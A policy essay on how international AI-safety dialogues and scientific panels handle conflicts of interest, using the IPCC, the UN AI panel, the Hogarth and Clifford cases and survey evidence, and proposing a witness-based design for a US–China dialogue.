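### Rules at international scientific panels

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had no conflict-of-interest policy for more than 20 years. In 2010, after critics found errors in its latest assessment, a group of national science academies reviewed its procedures. The reviewers noted questions about scientists who reviewed their own work and about the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, who had advised energy companies. An audit found no evidence that Pachauri had profited personally, but the IPCC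 had no agreed way to answer the critics until it adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011.

Under the policy, individuals disclose their interests confidentially and a standing committee reviews them. The policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strong opinion that brings no personal gain. This distinction would be useful in AI dialogues, where someone who campaigns for a pause in AI development doesn't have a conflict of interest merely because they hold that view.

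Other bodies publish more about their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' disclosure forms, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, according to *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). A committee that reads confidential forms can deal with conflicts of interest, but outsiders have to trust it. After a leak at an AI company, a Chinese ministry might not trust a committee of Western academics, but it could search a public database itself.

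The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members and two chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The members act in a personal capacity and not for any government, company or institution, according to Mila, Bengio's institute. Governments argued about how independent the panel should be from them, but broadly agreed on protecting it from big technology companies (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*).

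The General Assembly resolution that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has a clause on conflicts of interest. But the membership list in the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) gives only each member's name and country, and Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of members' interests in the report. The report lists the funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in the technology industry, but not how much each gave or on what conditions.

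Tucker and colleagues stress that this isn't evidence of undue influence. They want the panel to publish full declarations, but they don't think disclosure is enough, so they also want a standing committee and rules on when members should step aside. Their article discloses that Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and its publisher discloses that it has received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's funders. A reader can take both facts into account and still find the criticism convincing.

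Members' disclosure forms would not reveal every way companies can influence the panel. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's report warns about developers testing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Misleading test results published by the exposed company could make the panel's conclusions wrong even if no member had ever worked there.

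Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit in Britain and whose second edition came out in February 2026. The report lists its writers, advisers and reviewers with their institutions. This is more informative than a name and a country, but like the dialogues' participant lists, it doesn't show shares or former jobs.

### What disclosure could do after a leak

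Disclosing ties would not have warned the professor in Beijing about the company's plan. A researcher who didn't know about the plan could fill in the disclosure form honestly while the company's leaders were drafting the memo, and anyone who did know would leave it out.

But the forms would show her who had been linked to the company and who had not. They would be more convincing than anything people said after the company was disgraced, when everyone would have a reason to play down their links, because people would have filled them in a year earlier, before anyone knew which company would be in trouble. Dates would help too, since if the leaders wrote the memo in summer 2026, an engineer who left in 2022 is much less likely to have seen it than one who left that autumn.

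Disclosure would move suspicion onto people with ties, as in the earlier example of a room of 20 people, so some innocent employees might refuse to attend. Most would gain little by refusing, though, because their jobs are usually easy to look up.

The professor couldn't show the forms to her ministry without breaking the Chatham House rule. A convenor could ask everyone to agree beforehand to an exception that would give governments the forms if serious misconduct came out at a company named in them. Participants would then know the risk before they signed.

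The forms are useful only if people fill them in accurately. American drug companies must report their payments to doctors, so researchers can compare those reports with what the doctors declare. *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies* found discrepancies in a small group of highly paid doctors. Sah describes a study in which only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a public website of these payments, so publishing information doesn't guarantee that people see it. The reporting law doesn't cover AI developers, which makes their payments to academics harder to check.

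In the 20-person example, ten people had ties to the exposed company and ten did not. Suppose one in ten of the tied people left the tie off the form. On average, 11 people would declare no tie, and one of them (about 9%) would in fact have a tie. If four in ten left it off, 14 people would declare no tie, and four of them (about 29%) would have one. The professor would have good reason to trust a form that declared no tie in the first case, and much less reason in the second.

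A convenor could find some undisclosed ties by searching company websites, grant databases and the funding statements in published papers. Shares in a private company would be much harder to find, so the convenor would have to rely on participants' honesty, perhaps with a warning that anyone who hid a tie would not be invited again.

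## Does keeping tied participants out protect a channel?

Even if everyone fills in the forms honestly, a developer's employees stay in the meeting. A convenor who wants to go further can limit what they take part in, ask them to give something up, or stop inviting them. Stronger measures would make a later leak less damaging, but the dialogue would lose some of the people who know the most advanced models best.

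### From recusal to exclusion

The table lists six measures from weakest to strongest and matches them to the professor's three suspicions about the company's researchers: that they knew about the plan, that they carried home information that helped the plan, and that they made the company look cooperative.

| Measure | What a company researcher does | Which suspicion it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Leaves the room for topics that affect the company | Carrying information, but only from the sessions missed |
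| Information barrier | Agrees not to report back to certain colleagues | Carrying information, if everyone keeps the agreement |
| Divestment | Sells any shares in the company | None directly, but it removes a reason to help the company |
| Waiting period | Joins the dialogue only some time after leaving the company | All three in part, and more so as time passes |
| Separate sessions | Speaks to the others, then leaves | Carrying information, apart from what the questions reveal |
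| Full exclusion | Does not attend | All three, for the ties the convenor knows about |

Recusal works well when a conflict is narrow. A committee member whose spouse has applied for a grant can step outside while the others discuss that application. At a dialogue on frontier AI, nearly every topic affects the developers, so an employee who stepped out for every conflict would miss most of the meeting. Recusal makes more sense for a convenor's board, where a member with ties to a developer could leave while the others choose participants or decide whether to accept a donation.

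An information barrier is less restrictive but harder to check. The researchers could attend everything and promise not to write trip reports. After the leak, only the company's files could show whether they had kept the promise.

Divestment would not change the professor's mind much about who knew of the plan, because an ordinary shareholder probably knew nothing. It would reassure her more about a convenor or donor whom she suspected of ignoring the company's faults to protect an investment.

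Waiting periods work because inside information goes out of date. The British government applies this reasoning to people moving the other way, from government to companies. Liam Booth-Smith, a former chief of staff at 10 Downing Street, applied to join Anthropic more than 11 months after leaving office. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments accepted in its *Advice Letter* (2025) that the gap and a change of government had reduced the value of what he knew. It still barred him from lobbying the British government, or dealing with it for Anthropic, until two years after he left office.

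The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments was less sure about Rishi Sunak, who became a senior adviser to Anthropic. Although 14 months had passed since he was prime minister, the committee wrote in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that it was still hard to show that everything he had learned was obsolete. Likewise, an engineer who left a developer 14 months ago might still know a lot about the people who wrote a recent memo, even without knowing anything about the memo itself.

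Excluding all tied participants does the most to reduce suspicion. In the earlier example of 20 people, excluding everyone tied to a developer cut the chance that somebody present had known about the plan from 53% to about 10%. But exclusion does not always persuade the other side. The UN replaced inspectors on loan from governments with its own employees, and Iraq still kept the new inspectors out for almost three years.

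### Ian Hogarth's shares

Ian Hogarth owned shares in several AI companies when he became chair of the British government's AI taskforce, the forerunner of its safety institute, in June 2023. Four of the companies fell within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three and arranged not to profit personally from the fourth, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. He also sold his stake in Faculty, which officials had judged out of scope. This was sensible, because the taskforce worked with Faculty that year.

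The sale price was the value of the shares on the date he became chair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stake was worth £1 million in June 2023 and £3 million when he found a buyer. He would receive £1 million. Nothing he did as chair could raise that sum, and he had no reason to delay the sale in the hope of a better price.

Under two other main terms, Hogarth agreed to recuse himself from government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information with his outside interests. Because he remained a partner at the investment firm Plural, he also agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. Even with this fairly thorough divestment, the arrangement relied on recusal and an information barrier for the interests he kept.

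The public could not read these terms for more than a year. When the chair of a House of Lords committee asked about them in September 2023, Munby (2023), then the department's most senior civil servant, replied that she had reviewed his holdings in detail and signed a joint statement with him. She summarised the approach but withheld the statement as commercially sensitive. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published his interests in October 2024, 16 months after his appointment. Until then, sceptics had to trust the department that had appointed him. If Anthropic had had a hidden plan and it had leaked in that period, a sale on secret terms would have reassured few people.

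### Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic

Matt Clifford, who helped set up the taskforce and the 2023 AI summit, was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends British public money on high-risk science. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he intended to join Anthropic, and in August they agreed terms that would let him do both jobs. The science minister later told a parliamentary committee that, under these terms, Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would prevent the company from exploiting what he learned at ARIA (McDonald, 2026).

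Clifford's job at Anthropic became public on 2 September. He would lead the company's work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. Anthropic replied to the first criticisms the same day. It said that he would recuse himself from anything involving the company, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on purchases and programme spending, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*.

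ARIA had a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI suppliers. Anthropic said that Clifford neither took part in the licence discussions nor saw them, because ARIA's executives handled them behind an "ethical wall" with outside lawyers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. This is a reasonable defence of the purchasing decisions, but ARIA also funds a lot of AI research, and its chair could learn useful things about the field without discussing a contract.

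Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. Clifford resigned two days later, saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

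Another committee chair, Liam Byrne, then asked what criteria officials had used and whether they had considered how the arrangement would look. He also asked the government to publish its assessment (Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

In his reply to Onwurah on 18 September, McDonald defended the process, saying that officials had followed the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, that the department's top civil servant had agreed the terms, and that officials had kept them under review. Clifford would stay until 6 November under stricter conditions. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic before then, and had to tell the department every two weeks how it was using the safeguards. Clifford also had to avoid using his position, or appearing to use it, to help Anthropic's fundraising or public profile. That condition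 addresses the same worry as the professor's third suspicion, that a company gains respectability from the people it sends. McDonald did not give the criteria Byrne had asked about or explain when recusal would not be enough.

Two committee chairs criticised the arrangement, but Parliament did not vote on it, so The Next Web overstated the case when it concluded that Parliament had disagreed with the department within days. Accounts differ on whether Clifford chose to leave or had to. Nobody alleged that he had acted improperly, and both ARIA and Anthropic maintained that the ethical wall had held. The safeguards may well have worked as designed and still failed to convince the people they were meant to reassure.

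Recusal could not have answered some of the objections. Darling (2026) complained in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI Strategy* that British startups would now compete against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was meant to champion them. Clifford would keep the same contacts even if he left the room whenever ARIA discussed Anthropic.

The main difference between the two cases is that Hogarth gave up the shares that conflicted most directly with his post, while Clifford planned to keep both jobs. This probably explains much of why people reacted differently, although AI companies were also far more controversial by 2026.

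In an earlier post, Clifford had accepted terms much like Hogarth's. As the prime minister's adviser on AI from January 2025, he agreed to make no new investments in the field and to sell his stake in Faculty for no more than its value when he signed, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. He also had to stay out of his venture capital company's investment decisions for ten weeks after the post ended. British officials were therefore fairly strict about an adviser's shares in 2025, but in 2026 they let the chair of a public body take a senior job at a developer.

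Neither case involved wrongdoing or a dialogue with China. The critics were British politicians and commentators who had no reason to think that Anthropic might attack them. Chinese officials who had just read the invented memo would probably be much less patient with a chair who promised to step out when there was a conflict of interest. If the chair of a dialogue takes a job at a developer, the convenor should find another chair.

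### Do safeguards reassure ordinary people?

American experiments on how people judge food research suggest that the partner matters more than the precautions. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, asked 526 adults about an imaginary study of trans fats. Each read that the study would be run by some combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, then rated on a seven-point scale how fair the research was likely to be.

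Including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.92 points. Including the campaign group raised it by 0.41, so a critical partner offset less than half of the drop. In a second experiment, in which 627 people were asked about genetically modified grain, including the company lowered the rating by 0.73 points and including the campaign group raised it by 0.27.

The same team then tested safeguards in two experiments, with 1,263 and 1,076 people. They told some participants that the researchers would keep the funders at arm's length, that an independent board would oversee the work, or that the researchers would publish all their data. *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence* (Besley, Zahry and colleagues, 2019) reports that a single safeguard seemed to help only a little, and that combining safeguards added little more.

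People at a dialogue know far more about the subject than these volunteers did, and can see whether the chair is fair. But the volunteers were judging a topic that few Americans feel strongly about, and Besley and colleagues expected safeguards to help even less on a politicised one. They also cite evidence that fair procedures persuade people most when they see the decision-maker as one of their own group. A Chinese ministry would be hard to reassure about an American convenor because the subject is politicised and the convenor is an outsider.

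### What a dialogue loses without company staff

Expert committees generally have trouble finding members who know the subject and have no stake in it. McComas (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, points out that science policy advisers need expertise to give good advice, but their committee's credibility also depends on whether people see them as neutral. In frontier AI, a handful of companies hold much of the expertise, and even the British institute recruits from them.

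An outside scientist can test a released model, but only the developer's staff know what its unreleased models can do, which safeguards failed in internal trials, and how long it took them to notice when an agent did something it shouldn't. A former employee knows some of this. A three-year waiting period would make them less suspect but also less useful, because their knowledge would be about models that nobody uses any more.

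Some analysts think that dialogues already have too few technical experts. Xu, at an American think tank, and Sun, at Tsinghua University, wrote in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (2024) that most participants in recent Track II talks on AI were foreign policy and military professionals. They worried that these participants would concentrate on geopolitics and neglect the technology. They wanted more scientists and industry experts to turn the talks towards solving technical problems. They gave no count of participants, and most lists are private, so the size of the imbalance is hard to know. Adding academic scientists could correct part of it without involving company staff.

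### What scientists could settle on their own

A scientists-only dialogue could settle questions that people can answer with published evidence and good arguments. Its members could agree on what counts as an AI agent escaping human control, which abilities should worry both countries, and how to design a test that two laboratories could run separately before comparing results. They could also work out whether inspectors could in principle detect a large training run from a data centre's electricity use. Pugwash scientists made progress on a similar question when they discussed how to detect underground nuclear tests.

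Scientists without ties to developers would struggle with questions about what developers can and will do. Suppose they propose that each country should report a serious AI incident within 24 hours. An engineer at a developer might object that reconstructing what thousands of agents did takes three days, and suggest a short warning on the first day and a full report later. Without that engineer, the scientists might recommend a deadline that every company would miss. The scientists also couldn't promise that any company would follow their advice. Company staff often can't promise this either, but they know whom to ask.

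Deciding who counts as a scientist raises another difficulty. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a rule against developers' staff would remove many more Chinese participants than Western ones. Some Chinese institutions might think this was the rule's purpose.

### A design for 20 people

Instead of excluding company staff entirely, a convenor could let them speak but not run the meeting. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, does this when it assesses whether something causes cancer. Experts with a conflict of interest can attend as "invited specialists", but they may not chair a meeting or draft text about the cancer data, according to IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018). Observers, who may come from industry, have a smaller role. According to IARC, they declare their interests, speak only if the chair invites them, usually after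 a discussion of the data, and take no part in the evaluation.

Suppose a convenor applies a similar idea to a US–China dialogue that has 16 members and four witnesses and meets twice a year for two days. Seven members come from each country, and the chair and one other member come from elsewhere. No member has a job, board seat, advisory post, grant or shares at an American or Chinese frontier developer, and none has worked for one in the past three years. Geoffrey Hinton's time at Google, for example, would have stopped counting in May 2026. Five members draft the joint statement.

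The witnesses are two people from an American developer and two from a Chinese one. They receive written questions in advance, answer them on the first morning, take further questions from members, and leave before lunch. The drafters keep a list of every recommendation that depends on what a witness told them.

Members declare their interests every year and report any change at once, as Clifford had to do as the prime minister's adviser. They must also tell the convenor when they start discussing a job with a developer, and they leave the group on the day they accept one. Clifford's new job became public 33 days after officials learned of it. In a small dialogue, it could look very bad afterwards if only the convenor had known about a member's new employer for a month.

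The money comes from several sources, none of them a developer or an industry body that developers fund. In this invented example, the annual budget is $600,000. An American foundation and a Chinese university pay $200,000 each, a third country's government pays $100,000, and a donor who owns shares in a developer pays the last $100,000. The convenor tells everyone about the shares. If that developer were disgraced, the convenor could refuse the donor's money and still have five-sixths of the budget. Banning such donors would avoid the tie altogether, but investors in AI companies pay for much of the existing work on AI safety, so a new dialogue might not find enough money without them.

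Before the first meeting, everyone signs a rule about what will happen if documents suggest that a participant's company has seriously deceived the others. The rule takes effect when the chair and one member from each country agree that the documents are probably genuine.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Same day | The convenor suspends the company's witnesses and makes clear that this is not a finding against them |
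| Within a week | Every member and both governments receive the participants' declarations and a list of the company's people who attended, with dates |
| Within a month | The drafters publish a note on which recommendations relied on the company's evidence |
| Next planned meeting | The members meet on schedule, without the company, and discuss the leak first |
| After a year | The members decide whether the company may send witnesses again |

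The fixed date for the next meeting may be the most useful part. Without it, one side would have to propose meeting again during a scandal, and might look naive or disloyal at home for asking first. With a date already set, attending is the default, though anyone could still stay away.

### If the memo leaked

Under this design, the two researchers from the company in the invented memo would have been witnesses. When the memo leaked, the professor would still not know whether they had known about the plan. If she put the chance at 20% for each of them, as in the earlier example, the new rules would give her no reason to change that estimate. But it would matter less to her, because the two researchers had not chosen the participants, drafted the statement or heard the private discussions. If she gave each of the 16 members a 0.5% chance of having known, the chance that anyone in those discussions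 had known would be about 8%.

The researchers would also have had less to report back. The Chinese expert who mentioned how long data centres would need to recover from an intrusion would probably have told only the members, after the witnesses had left. But the members' questions could still have revealed something. If they had asked the witnesses several times about recovering from an intrusion, a careful listener might have guessed that Chinese data centres were badly prepared.

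The design does little to address the suspicion that the company wanted to look cooperative. Its lobbyists could still have told officials in Washington that it was helping a dialogue with China. The convenor could ask companies not to advertise their participation, much as McDonald asked Clifford not to let his position raise Anthropic's profile, but outsiders wouldn't hear what a company's lobbyists said in private.

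A witness could also have misled the members. If the researchers had sincerely described safeguards that the company's leaders planned to switch off, the joint statement might contain bad advice. The drafters' list would show which recommendations to recheck, but governments might already have acted on them.

Some members would have friends at the company, and might have talked to them about the meetings without breaking any rule. A member could also have hidden a tie. If one of the 16 had secretly advised the company, and the professor would have given an adviser a 5% chance of having known, the figure for the private discussions would be about 12%, not 8%. The change is small, but discovering the lie would probably make her doubt the other declarations too.

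The witness system has drawbacks even if nothing leaks. People who answer questions for a morning and then leave do not get to know the others as Pugwash participants did during long evenings together. Companies might also find the arrangement too much like a hearing and send lawyers or lobbyists instead of engineers, in which case the members would have the awkwardness of a company in the room without much of its expertise.

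None of these rules would stop a company from making a hidden plan or stop Beijing from blaming Washington for it. If Beijing did blame Washington, the professor's ministry might forbid her to travel to the next meeting, even though every American member had been free of company ties for years.
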